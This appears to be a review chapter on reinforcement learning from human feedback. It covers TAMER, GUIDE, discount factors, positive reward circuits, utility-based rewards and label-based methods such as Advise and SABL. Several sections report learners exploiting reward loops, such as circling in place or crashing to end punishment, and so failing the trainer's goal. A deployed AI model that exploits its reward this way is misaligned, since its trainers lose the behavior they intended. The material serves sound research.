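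Nine people each played two games, practiced giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained a new learner for 15 minutes. After seven minutes of training, the learners' average score was higher than the trainers', and by the end it had passed that of a professional game tester. Six of the nine trainers produced a learner that played better than they did. Five other people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their learners did not learn to play. Double DQN and A3C, two deep reinforcement learning algorithms that learned from the game's score, also failed to learn the game in 15 minutes. Earlier experiments had found that they did badly even after at least 50 million steps.

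Two games give only a rough measure of how well a person bowls, but the comparison with the other algorithms doesn't depend on that measure. *Bowling* also suits the method, because each ball involves only a few decisions (where to stand, when to release the ball and when to make it spin) and the trainer sees the result within seconds. In their survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), Zhang, Torabi and colleagues take the *Bowling* result as confirmation that a trainer's skill does not limit the learner's. They also describe a successor, DQN-TAMER, which trains one learner on human reward and another on the game's score, then averages their policies.

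### Continuous feedback from fifty trainers

Many studies in this field had fewer than ten trainers, who were sometimes the researchers themselves. Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) built *CREW*, a software platform meant to make larger experiments practical. It runs many sessions in parallel, lets people watch and rate a learner in real time, and includes tests of the trainers' cognitive abilities. The team used it to run sessions with 50 people within a week.

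GUIDE, a method that Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) tested on this platform, replaces the two keys with a window on the screen. The trainer moves the mouse up and down in the window to give a rating between −1 and 1, and the program reads it at every step. To allow for the trainer's delay, GUIDE shifts all ratings back by two seconds in a bowling game and one second in the other tasks. The researchers chose these figures after trying the tasks themselves.

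GUIDE also drops TAMER's main premise, that the trainer's rating is a final judgment of the action. Bahrpeyma classes TAMER and Deep TAMER as methods that replace a task's own reward with predicted human reward. GUIDE adds the two rewards together and maximizes the return with a discount factor of 0.99. During training, a second network learns to predict the trainer's ratings, and after ten minutes it supplies the ratings in her place.

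The 50 trainers were adults with no experience of the tasks. Besides bowling, they taught a learner to find treasure in a maze that it could only partly see and to catch an opponent in a game of hide-and-seek. The study compared GUIDE with an improved Deep TAMER that could handle continuous actions and with two reinforcement learning algorithms that had no trainer. All the methods performed about equally well in bowling. In the other two tasks, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than that of the same algorithm without a trainer. Its advantage over Deep TAMER was up to 40 points for all 50 trainers and up to 50 points for the 15 who scored best on the cognitive tests.

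These figures imply that Deep TAMER did worse than a learner with no trainer on at least one maze task. That is a poor result for the purely myopic approach, but looking further ahead was only one of GUIDE's advantages. Its learner also received the task's own reward and a rating at every step, which Deep TAMER did not. The experiment doesn't show how much each advantage contributed. To find out, one could give Deep TAMER's reward model the same continuous ratings and then vary the discount factor with and without the task's reward.

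### Ratings that drift

GUIDE's second network relies on a trainer giving the same rating to the same behavior whenever she sees it. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) went back to the ratings from the 50 trainers and compared pairs of short clips that looked nearly identical but came from different times in the same session. The ratings were often very different. Ji and Chen think that people reward exploration early on and later expect the learner to go straight for the goal. Some of the differences could also come from the fixed delay, since a trainer who reacts a little late will have her rating attached to the wrong clip.

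Their solution is to compare ratings only with others from about the same time. The program takes ten consecutive clips, which cover about five seconds, and turns their ratings into 45 pairwise comparisons. If two ratings differ by less than 5 percent of the full range, it counts them as a tie. It then fits a reward model to the comparisons and uses that model once the trainer has left.

The new method produced better learners than GUIDE in all three tasks when it used the 15 trainers who had scored best on the cognitive tests. With all 50 trainers, the results were mixed, and the method did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. It did best when Ji and Chen fitted a separate model to each trainer and had the 50 models vote on each comparison. In the two maze tasks, learners trained with this vote beat learners trained with a reward that experts had designed by hand.

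The voting version should have an advantage because it uses about eight hours of feedback for each maze task, compared with ten minutes for GUIDE. But the extra data can't be the only reason for its success. When Ji and Chen trained a single model on all the feedback, it did better in bowling but could not match the voting version in the mazes. They think the trainers' conflicting ratings impaired its training.

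Other recent work suggests that people may need to see more than a moment's behavior to judge it. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated recorded clips of up to 200 steps, because the researchers had found 50 steps too short for people to assess the behavior properly. This makes it seem less plausible that trainers can judge every step, although a trainer who watches live has also seen everything that came before.

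### Reward read from faces

Trainers press keys less often as training goes on, but they may still smile or frown. Li and colleagues tested whether a program could use these expressions as reward. At a science museum in Amsterdam, they had 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 train a Mario character for up to 15 minutes, and kept the data from 498 of them. Only the two keys that visitors pressed affected the character, but some visitors were told that their facial expressions would count too. Some saw a leaderboard that compared them with the friends or relatives training beside them.

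Li and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict, from two seconds of video around each key press, whether the key press was a reward or a punishment. They tested the network on the faces of people who were not in its training data.

| What trainers experienced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither the instruction about faces nor the leaderboard | 66% |
| Instruction about faces | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
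| Both | 78% |

Random guessing would have been right about half the time. The network did best with people who were competing and deliberately making faces, so 66 percent is probably closer to the accuracy it could achieve with someone training a machine at home.

To see whether these predictions were good enough to learn from, Li and colleagues replayed the recorded sessions with the predicted signals in place of the key presses. At the three lower accuracy levels, the learners did only slightly better than with random signals. At the highest, they reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 when the program was told whether each press was a reward or a punishment.

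A real system would face a harder problem. The network processed only moments when the trainer had pressed a key, which showed that she was giving feedback. Without the keys, the program would have to determine whether a smile was about Mario or about something a relative had just said.

### The costs of a verdict on every action

The better a TAMER learner's reward model generalizes, the less the trainer has to micromanage. Kermitbot's trainer has to teach every move of the route, whereas what the Tetris program learns about holes applies to every board. A model that generalizes better could therefore reduce the trainer's work even if the learner still considers only immediate reward.

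Even a better model of this kind would store a policy instead of a goal. After training, Kermitbot's model holds a preferred move for each cell but does not identify the water as the destination. If someone blocks the corridor, the robot keeps pushing against the new wall until a trainer comes back and punishes it. VI-TAMER, a later version by Knox and Stone, can plan a new route by using a discount factor near 1, but this brings back the problem of positive circuits.

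A TAMER learner can also unlearn correct behavior when the trainer stops praising it, as MacGlashan and colleagues saw with a physical robot. If the learner counts silence as zero reward, its prediction for the correct action can eventually fall below its prediction for a worse action that the trainer once mildly approved of. The learner then switches to the worse action.

Skipping silence, as the original TAMER does, prevents this, but the agent can still unlearn correct behavior in another way. Suppose the trainer has stopped praising good moves and now only punishes mistakes. In the worked example of credit assignment, if the mistake was the step that began at 0.8 seconds, 80 percent of the credit for the punishment goes to the two steps before it, which may have been correct. Earlier in training, her praise would have offset this misplaced punishment. Without it, the predicted reward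 for the correct steps gradually falls, even though the trainer still considers them correct.

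## Maximizing human reward over the long run

A learner that takes later rewards into account could need much less from its trainer. Suppose Kermitbot's trainer gives +1 when the robot reaches the water and gives no other reward. With γ = 0.99, the shortest route from the start has a return of 0.99¹⁸, or about 0.83, and every extra move lowers the return, so this one reward is enough to specify the whole route. The robot can then find its own way round an obstacle or take a shortcut that the trainer has overlooked. With γ = 0.7, the shortest route still has the highest return, but that return is only about 0.0016, and even a small error in the reward model can hide the difference between it and longer routes.

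These advantages depend on what the trainer's signals convey. Knox and Stone point out that a trainer who gives +1 for each move she would have made herself and −1 for every other move has conveyed only a policy. Some of their trainers described strategies like this. A farsighted learner can add up such rewards perfectly and still not learn that the water is the goal.

### Why the goal becomes unattractive

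A more serious problem is that a positive circuit can keep a farsighted learner from the goal. Take again a robot that earns 0.5 per move on average by stepping back and forth. If it does this forever, its return is about

G = 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + …

Multiplying the series by γ gives the same series without its first term. So G − γG = 0.5, and therefore

G = 0.5 ÷ (1 − γ)

| Discount factor γ | Return from repeating the loop forever |
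|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 50 |
| 1 | unlimited |

A robot one move from the water has to weigh the reward for that last move, which ends the episode, against the return from the loop. At γ = 0.7, two presses of the reward key are enough to make the water the better choice. At γ = 0.99, the trainer would have to press the key more than fifty times for a move that lasts 0.8 seconds. At γ = 1, the usual setting for episodic tasks with a programmed reward, no finite reward is enough.

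Researchers who add hints to programmed rewards described such loops in the late 1990s. Knox and Stone connected them to human reward, where they are likely to be common because people tend to give more reward than punishment. Ho and colleagues describe two ways a trainer can break a loop. She can reward the robot only for reaching the goal, or she can punish backward steps enough to cancel the reward for forward ones. But the first method leaves the robot with nothing to learn from until it reaches the water by chance, and the second requires her to keep the total reward around every possible loop at or below zero.

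### The short horizons of earlier systems

If positive circuits are common, designers who tried large discount factors should have run into trouble. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), collected the discount factors used in earlier projects, writing to some of the researchers for unpublished values. The projects that used human reward had mostly chosen lower values than is usual with programmed rewards, where γ is rarely below 0.9. Nobody seems to have remarked on this pattern before.

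| System | Discount factor |
|---|---|
| TAMER | 0 |
| Cobot | 0.7 |
| Thomaz and Breazeal's simulated kitchen | 0.75 |
| Suay and Chernova's robot | 0.75 |
| Two projects with Morales as a co-author | 0.9 |
| Pilarski and colleagues' prosthesis controller | 0.99 |

The prosthesis controller was one of the more myopic systems when discounting is measured in seconds rather than time steps, although its γ of 0.99 makes it look like an exception. Its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second, or 200 steps, away counts for 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent of its value. Over one of Kermitbot's 0.8-second moves, the same discounting would amount to a γ of about 0.2.

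The pattern fits the positive-circuit explanation but is weak evidence for it, since the designers may have chosen small discount factors for other reasons, for example because they make learning easier. Knox and Stone therefore varied the discount factor themselves.

### Episodic tasks

Their first experiment used mountain car, the task of rocking a car up a hill. Knox and Stone took the final reward models of 19 people who had trained the car with TAMER and kept these models fixed. A reinforcement learning program was then trained on each model for 4,000 attempts at each of 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. An attempt ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

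At γ = 1, cars trained on all 19 models got the worst possible result, using up their 400 steps every time. At γ = 0.99, this happened with 18 of the models. Yet the cars were succeeding at their learning objective, since for every model the car collected more predicted human reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched cars trained on five of the models at γ = 1 and saw each one cycle through roughly the same positions and speeds. Performance was often good at first, for a period that varied by model, then quickly collapsed as training continued.

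This experiment isolates the effect of the discount factor, because the reward model stays the same while γ changes. But all 19 people had trained a myopic car. They might have given different rewards to a farsighted one, particularly if they saw it going in circles.

The water-finding experiment allowed for this by having each person teach a robot that already used the discount factor under test. The robot ran a program called *VI-TAMER*, which fits a reward model in the same way as TAMER but chooses its moves by planning. For each cell s, it keeps a value V(s), an estimate of the best return available from there. It repeatedly updates these values by the rule

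V(s) ← the largest, over all actions a, of Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)

where Ĥ(s, a) is the predicted human reward and s′ is the cell to which the action leads. This method is called *value iteration*. If the model predicts +1 for entering the water and zero for everything else, the cell beside the water gets a value of 1, the cell before it 0.99 and the one before that 0.98, until the values lead back to the start. At each move, the robot picks the action with the largest Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′). With γ = 0, the second term disappears and VI-TAMER becomes TAMER. The program has a map of the grid, so it knows where each action leads and can plan almost perfectly.

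Knox and Stone compared discount factors (γ) of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1, with usable data from seven to ten trainers for each. A robot was fully successful if it reached the water five times within 300 moves. Success fell as γ rose. Robots with γ = 0 succeeded significantly more often than those with γ = 0.9 or γ = 1. The difference between 0 and 0.7 was too small to establish with so few trainers.

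The shift toward punishment was large. All ten trainers of fully myopic robots gave more reward than punishment, but most trainers of robots with γ = 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment. One trainer whose robot had γ = 0.9 reported that it hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. The highest ratio of reward to punishment at which any robot reached the water also fell as the discount factor rose, as expected if farsighted robots are more easily drawn into loops.

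Adapting was usually not enough, since 35 of the 42 reward models (83.3 percent) still contained a positive circuit. The other seven all came from trainers who gave at least 1.5 times as much punishment as reward. It seems that a trainer has to be harsher than most people are inclined to be to make the robot's objective safe at γ = 1, and even then she may leave a positive circuit.

### Turning the goal into a gateway

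A farsighted robot avoids the water because all reward stops there. Knox and Stone removed this penalty by making the task continuing, which doesn't require the trainer to do anything differently. The program treats the robot's return from the water to the start as an ordinary move, so rewards from the next round count toward the value of reaching the water in this one.

The benefit is easiest to see with two trainers who agree about every move but differ in generosity. The strict trainer gives 0 for a correct move and −1 for a wrong one. The generous trainer gives +1 and 0, which is the same feedback with 1 added throughout. In general, adding a constant c to every reward in a task that never ends adds

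c + cγ + cγ² + … = c ÷ (1 − γ)

to the return. This amount is the same for every state and every action, so it cannot change which action is best. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, every return simply goes up by 100.

In an episodic task, the extra reward stops when the episode does. If n moves remain, the return goes up by

c × (1 − γⁿ) ÷ (1 − γ)

which is larger when n is larger. With the same c and γ, a robot that goes straight to the water in 19 moves gains 17.4, and one that wanders for 100 moves first gains about 63. Generosity thus becomes a reason to delay.

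| Trainer | Task | Return from the shortest route | Return from stepping back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Episodic | 0 | about −50 |
| Generous | Episodic | 17.4 | about 50 |
| Strict | Continuing | 0 | about −50 |
| Generous | Continuing | 100 | about 50 |

Only the generous trainer's robot in the episodic task fails to go to the water.

However, this argument applies only when the excess reward is the same for every move. In a continuing task, a farsighted robot still prefers a loop if the loop gives more reward per move than the route to the goal. For example, the dog trainers in Ho and colleagues' experiments who rewarded steps in either direction would still make walking back and forth as rewarding as completing the task. A trainer who gradually praises the correct route less could also make some other loop relatively attractive. The continuing version therefore solves the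 problem of reward that is too positive overall, but the trainer must still reward progress more than wandering.

In practice, this was enough on Kermitbot's grid. Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with the continuing version and 107 usable trainers. With γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 robots reached the water five times within 300 moves, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. Success rates were similar for all discount factors below 1, with the highest at γ = 0.99. A poorer result is expected at γ = 1 because every loop with a net positive reward then has an unlimited return, so the robot cannot rank these loops by return.

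In the episodic version, generous trainers tended to have robots that failed, whereas in the continuing version, robots that did better tended to have received a higher ratio of reward to punishment. This second correlation was statistically significant only for discount factors up to 0.9. Knox and Stone knew of no earlier case in which people had successfully trained a farsighted learner with live reward.

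### What the farsighted robots had learned

If robots with γ = 0 and γ = 0.99 reach the water about equally often, there is little reason to accept the difficulties of γ = 0.99 unless those robots have learned something more. Knox and Stone tested whether they had, using the robots that had already learned to reach the water reliably.

In one test, each robot started in turn from ten cells away from the shortest route, some of which it might never have visited. A robot passed if it reached the water within 100 moves. Of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99, 18 passed from all ten cells, and robots with smaller discount factors generally did worse. This would be expected if the farsighted robots had learned where to go and the others had mainly learned which moves to make. But the robots had also explored different parts of the grid during training, so the farsighted robots may have done better partly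 because they had received feedback in more of the test cells.

The second test blocked the shortest route with an obstacle two cells below the water. Nine of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99 found another way within 100 moves. Only one of 14 with γ = 0.9 and one of 12 with γ = 1 did, and none with a discount factor below 0.9.

More than half of the most farsighted group failed too. Their trainers had probably conveyed a mixture of route and goal. If most of the reward was for moves along the old corridor, going back and forth in front of the obstacle may have brought more reward than a long detour that no trainer had rewarded. The two tests therefore support the idea that human reward can convey a goal, but not that it does so reliably. Knox and Stone also hope that a farsighted learner could find a much better policy than its trainer had in mind. Their grid could not test this, since anyone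 can see the shortest way to the water.

### Why success on a small grid did not settle the matter

VI-TAMER works because it can update all 30 cells many times between moves. No program could do this for the 2²⁰⁰ boards of Tetris. In large tasks, learners usually spend most of their effort on situations they can reach soon. Standard methods such as Sarsa, Q-learning and Monte Carlo tree search have this local bias, which is normally an advantage because many distant situations never come up.

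To see how local bias interacts with human reward, Knox and Stone wrote a second version of the program, called aVI-TAMER. Before each move, it simulates many 40-step paths from the robot's current cell and updates the values only along those paths. They compared it with VI-TAMER on the continuing version of the grid, using γ = 0.99 for both.

Performance dropped sharply with aVI-TAMER, the local version. The median robot took 250 moves to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 with VI-TAMER. Robots using aVI-TAMER were also significantly less likely to reach the water ten times before training ended. aVI-TAMER made fewer updates per move, but Knox and Stone doubt that this explains the result. There are four possible actions at each step, so even four times as many updates would extend an exhaustive search by less than one step.

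They think the cause is again the positivity of human reward, which this time gives visited cells higher values than unvisited ones. All values start at zero. When the trainer gives mostly positive reward, the cells near the robot soon have positive values, while distant cells stay at zero because the program has hardly updated them. The robot therefore stays where it is, and the program keeps updating the same cells. The trainer cannot correct this by rewarding moves near the water, because the robot never gets there. Maps of the learned values support this explanation, since many cells far from the robot still had their original value of zero.

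One remedy is to start with high values, so that places the robot hasn't tried look attractive. Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) explains why this is difficult with a human trainer. The robot would explore the whole grid, ignoring much of her feedback, and would seem unable to learn. The reward model also changes with nearly every signal. If the program resets its values to a high level each time, it loses what it has learned, but if it sets them high only once, the effect soon wears off. In the later article, Knox and Stone are more hopeful about a moderate version, which they had not tested, that starts from an estimate of the average reward.

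The local version performed about the same overall in the continuing task as in the episodic one. It may have been more stable in the continuing task, where 4 of the 11 robots that had completed a perfect round later relapsed, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic task. With so few robots, this difference could easily be chance.

Results were somewhat better in mountain car, where Knox and Stone returned to the 19 fixed reward models and made the task continuing as well, using a learning program that also had a local bias. The continuing version did better than the episodic one at every discount factor from 0.3 upward, and at γ = 0.99 the car needed about 153 fewer steps per attempt. The best discount factor was 0.7, but its advantage over γ = 0 was only about 8 steps and not statistically significant. Performance was still poor above 0.9.

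### A pit near the start

So far, an episode could end only in success. Trainers of episodic robots could therefore use the simple but counterintuitive strategy of punishing every move. The robot would learn to reach the water as quickly as possible, because that was the only way to end the punishment. Knox and Stone did not want to rely on this strategy because many real tasks can also end in failure. For example, a car that loses a point for every second on the road could learn to crash in order to stop losing points.

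They added a black pit to the grid, closer to the start than the water was. In the episodic version, falling into the pit ended the round, and a robot that received only punishment would do best to go straight to it. In the continuing version, both the pit and the water returned the robot to the start. Fifty-nine trainers with usable data taught robots that used γ = 0.99 and either VI-TAMER or the local version.

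VI-TAMER in the continuing task again did best. It was far more successful than in the episodic task, although its lead over the local version was less clear than before. Knox and Stone had expected the pit to widen the gap between the continuing and episodic tasks for the local version, but it did not. They suspect that the pit sometimes helped by serving as an intermediate destination, since a robot that went there collected feedback on cells it would otherwise have missed.

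In the episodic task, the local version succeeded more often than VI-TAMER, although it is the weaker planner. It was probably worse at finding the positive circuits that would have kept it from reaching the water. A weaker learner can therefore be more useful when the objective is wrong. But its good behavior does not show that the objective is sound, because a better learner may find a positive circuit that the weaker one missed.

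Knox and Stone recommend that if trainers might want to teach a task with a goal, the learner should either be myopic or treat the task as continuing, even if the task is naturally episodic. For practical applications they favor myopic learning, because most real tasks are too large for the learner to avoid local bias. For research they favor farsighted learning in continuing tasks, where they expect the greatest gains. They leave open how to make this approach work without near-perfect planning.

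### Later attempts in larger tasks

Positive circuits also appear in work on learning from people's comparisons between pairs of short clips. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) trained programs in 90 small grid worlds on comparisons from simulated trainers. One kind of learner picked the action with the highest learned score, and the other, farsighted kind maximized the sum of scores over time. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the total score around the best available loop predicted which would do better. If that total was positive, the farsighted learner never ended the episode. If it was negative, the farsighted learner always ended the episode, whether or not it should have.

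The scores can easily be too high or too low overall, because adding the same number to all of them does not change any comparison between clips of equal length. But it can turn a loop's total from negative to positive. Knox and colleagues reduced the problem by including zero-reward steps after the end of an episode in the clips, but some bias for or against ending the episode often remained. They also note that developers who fine-tune chatbots on comparisons usually treat each reply as a separate task, which amounts to γ = 0. The myopic trend has therefore continued in some of the most widely used systems.

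Even without loops, a designer must choose a discount factor when fitting the reward model. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) speculates that it should be the one people use when they judge behavior, because a reward function that explains their judgments under one discount factor may imply different behavior under another. But researchers disagree about how people discount the future, and one popular theory uses a curve that no single discount factor can reproduce. The paper also notes the lack of rigorous work on the subject.

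*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, describes the most ambitious farsighted learner. It controls a character in a simulated three-dimensional house, where a person might ask it to put a tissue roll in the bathtub or answer a question about what it sees. It first learned by imitating people. Raters then watched recordings and marked moments of progress or backsliding in carrying out the instruction. They made about 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 five-minute recordings, some of which showed people doing the tasks.

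The program did not treat these marks as rewards to add up. It used them to fit a *utility*, a score U for how well things stand at each moment, which should rise across a positive mark and fall across a negative one. The reward for each step is the change in utility, so the total over an episode is

(U₁ − U₀) + (U₂ − U₁) + … + (U_T − U_{T−1}) = U_T − U₀

All the intermediate scores cancel. If picking up the roll raises the utility from 0.2 to 0.6 and dropping it lowers the utility back to 0.2, the character gains nothing by repeating the two actions. A person with two keys might well reward each pickup more than she punishes each drop, which would create a loop with positive total reward. The cancellation is an imperfect safeguard, though, because the network estimates utility from everything that has happened so far and might score the second pickup higher than the first.

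When people gave the trained character new instructions and judged the results, its success rate was just over 90% of that of human players in the same role. On an automatic test of placing one object beside another, it succeeded about twice as often as a character trained only by imitation. Characters trained on programmed rewards for the automatic tests did well on them but did poorly with instructions from people, which suggests that the human marks provided something the programmed rewards lacked.

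This result shows that a learner can maximize a reward based on human judgments over many steps in a complex world, but not that it could do so with a single trainer's live signals. The raters marked recordings, so they could not adapt to the learner or stop praising it as it improved during training. The character also kept imitating people throughout reinforcement learning, which probably kept it away from many strange loops. GUIDE, the farsighted method with a mouse-controlled rating, comes closer to live teaching, but it also learns from the task's own reward. These two systems narrow the gap that Knox and Stone described but don't close it, because neither learns a large task farsightedly from one person's live rewards alone.

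## Treating reward as evidence about the right action

TAMER predicts the reward that a trainer gives by key press, and farsighted programs such as VI-TAMER add up that reward over many steps. A learner can also treat each press as a fallible label on an action, where "good" means that the action was probably right and "bad" means that it was probably wrong. A second "good" then makes the learner surer that the action is right but doesn't raise the action's estimated value. The learner never adds up labels from different states, so a trainer who rewards many steps of a loop doesn't make the loop more attractive.

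*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) argues that labels are also easier for the trainer to give. Suppose a robot knocks a chair into its path and then takes five sensible steps to get round it. If the robot adds up rewards, the trainer has to punish the mistake more heavily than she rewards the five steps combined, or the robot will gain reward by knocking the chair over again. If the robot treats her signals as labels, she only has to mark one action wrong and five right.

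### Counting labels

The Advise algorithm, from *Policy Shaping* (2013) by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, describes the trainer with a single number C, the probability that a label is right. It assumes that she knows the right answer and that independent errors occur between what she means and what the learner receives.

Suppose an action has received p labels of "right" and n of "wrong". The probability of this record is C^p × (1 − C)^n if the action is right and (1 − C)^p × C^n if it is wrong. If both possibilities start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the action is right as the first expression divided by the sum of the two. After canceling, only the difference Δ = p − n matters:

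P(right) = C^Δ ÷ (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If a trainer is right 80 percent of the time and an action has Δ = 2, the probability that the action is right is 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. The same labels are much weaker evidence if they come from an unreliable trainer.

| Trainer's reliability C | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
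| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.001 |

At C = 0.55, the learner needs a surplus of 14 "right" labels to reach the 0.94 that it reaches with a surplus of two from the better trainer. At C = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and below that the learner should do the opposite of what they indicate.

Silence leaves Δ unchanged. If a trainer with C = 0.8 praises a turn five times and then gives no feedback the next forty times, the probability that the turn is correct stays at 0.999.

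An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that counting labels amounts to converting them into values. The objection has some merit, because the logarithm of the odds that an action is right equals Δ × ln(C ÷ (1 − C)), so each label adds or subtracts a fixed amount, which is 1.39 when C = 0.8. But this amount measures the strength of the evidence about one action, and the learner does not try to maximize it as it would reward.

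### Combining labels with the learner's own experience

Griffith and colleagues designed Advise for tasks that also have a programmed reward, such as a game score. Their learner keeps a range of plausible values for the long-term return of each action. It draws many samples from these ranges and counts how often each action has the highest value, which gives it a policy based on its own experience. It then multiplies this policy by the one from the labels and rescales the result so the probabilities add up to 1.

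Suppose only one of two actions, left and right, is correct. From its own experience, the learner gives left a probability of 0.3 and right 0.7. The trainer has given left two more "correct" labels than "wrong" ones and has not labeled right at all. If each label is correct with probability C = 0.8, the labels alone give 0.94 for left and 0.06 for right. Multiplying the two estimates for each action gives 0.282 for left and 0.041 for right, so after normalizing, the learner goes left with probability 0.87. If C = 0.55, that probability is only 0.39. The learner's own experience can also outweigh a good trainer's labels. If further games reduce its own estimate for left to 0.01, the combined probability falls to 0.14 even with C = 0.8.

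Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two arcade games, with labels from a simulated trainer. Pac-Man had a 5×5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost, and Frogger had a 4×4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. When the trainer labeled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger over 300 games, on a scale where 0 is the performance of the same learner without a trainer and 1 is the best possible.

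The learner also needs an estimate of C. When 80 percent of the labels were right but the learner assumed 55 percent, it gained little from them. When it assumed 100 percent, it learned faster in both games than it did with the correct value. However, a learner that assumes C = 1 becomes certain of an action after a single surplus label, so if labels are rare, it may never recover from a wrong one.

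These tests were favorable to Advise because the simulated trainer made exactly the kind of random errors that the formula assumes. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found the results promising but called for experiments with people.

### Labels from people

Cederborg and colleagues had already run one such experiment. They showed 26 volunteers recordings of Pac-Man games on two boards and asked them to press one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man stood still for a moment after each move to give them time to respond. They then trained learners on both these labels and the game's own reward, with C set to 0.7. Since every learner eventually mastered the boards, they compared average scores over the first 1,000 games, which depend on how quickly each one learned.

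| Source of the labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 426 | 354 |
| Program that knew one winning strategy | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would count as good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would count as bad | 459 | 410 |

Cederborg and colleagues had expected people to do worse than the simulated trainer. But the simulated trainer marked any move that differed from its own strategy as bad, even if the move was part of another way to win, while people approved of several good strategies. The result therefore reflects the simulated trainer's weakness as much as the human trainers' strength.

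The volunteers were silent after about 30 percent of the moves. Learners did better when they counted this silence as "good" than when they counted it as "bad", even with labels from people who had been told that silence would mean "bad". Some of this benefit probably came from favoring moves that a competent player had made, rather than from silence meaning approval. A learner also did better with a "good" label on every recorded move than with a "bad" label on every one, because the recorded play was better than random.

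The trainers labeled recorded games, so they could not react to the learner, and the pauses made it mostly clear which move each label referred to. The experiment confirms that people's labels can speed up learning under these conditions, but it doesn't test live teaching.

### Inferring what silence means

Since some trainers use silence to approve and others to disapprove, any fixed interpretation will be wrong for somebody. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, describe an algorithm called SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) that includes this difference in its model of the trainer. In the model, she first judges whether the action was correct and gets this wrong with probability ε. If she judges it correct, she stays silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise rewards it. If she judges it incorrect, she stays silent with probability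 μ₋ and otherwise punishes it. The probabilities of silence are therefore

P(silence, if the action is correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence, if the action is incorrect) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

With ε = 0.05, three types of trainer give the following results.

| Type of trainer | μ₊ | μ₋ | Silence after a correct action | Silence after an incorrect action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
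| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% |

Silence from a reward-focused trainer is thus about six times as likely after a mistake as after a correct action. For a punishment-focused trainer the ratio is reversed, and silence from a balanced trainer is uninformative. With all three trainers, an explicit reward is 19 times as likely after a correct action as after an incorrect one, which is the ratio Advise would give with C = 0.95.

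SABL needs to know the type of trainer in advance, but an extended version, I-SABL, infers it. Suppose explicit signals have already made clear which action is correct in several situations. If the trainer often rewarded those actions but said nothing about the others, she is probably reward-focused. The program uses this estimate to interpret the rest of her silences, which improves its estimate of the correct actions, and repeats the two steps until its policy stops changing. In each situation it ends up choosing the action with the highest value of

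α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

where α is positive and β is positive if the trainer's silence suggests approval and negative if it suggests disapproval.

To test both versions, Loftin and colleagues had people teach an animated dog to chase rats away from a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 places, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. Across two studies with volunteers, trainers were reward-focused in 125 sessions, balanced in 93, punishment-focused in 6 and mostly silent in 3. The studies recruited some people for their experience with dogs, and dog trainers often avoid explicit punishment. When Mechanical Turk workers trained the same dog, 85 percent of the sessions were balanced.

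In the first volunteer study, SABL learned the whole task in 53 percent of sessions. Two programs that averaged the rewards for each action did so in 17 percent (ignoring silence) and 19 percent (counting silence as zero). SABL may have done better because it used only the last signal after each action, so a trainer who pressed the wrong key could correct the mistake at once. The other programs added up all the signals. The difference cannot come from interpreting silence better, because SABL assumed a balanced trainer and therefore ignored silence too.

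The second study is the better test of inferring the trainer's type. Most of its participants had trained dogs and tended to be reward-focused. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 percent of sessions, compared with 23 percent for SABL with the balanced assumption. Only 26 people finished training at least one dog, but the difference was statistically significant.

Experiments with simulated trainers show that a wrong assumption can impair learning. In a larger grid world, Loftin and colleagues counted the steps each learner needed to identify the behavior the trainer wanted.

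| How the learner interpreted silence | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the type of trainer | 69 steps | 76 steps |
| Knew the type of trainer | 65 steps | 51 steps |
| Ignored silence | 153 steps | 191 steps |
| Assumed the opposite type | usually failed | usually failed |

Inferring the trainer's type took at most half as many steps as ignoring silence, and it avoided the risk of guessing that type wrong. With a punishment-focused trainer, I-SABL needed only about 15 explicit signals. These trainers followed SABL's own model, so the gain may be smaller with real trainers.

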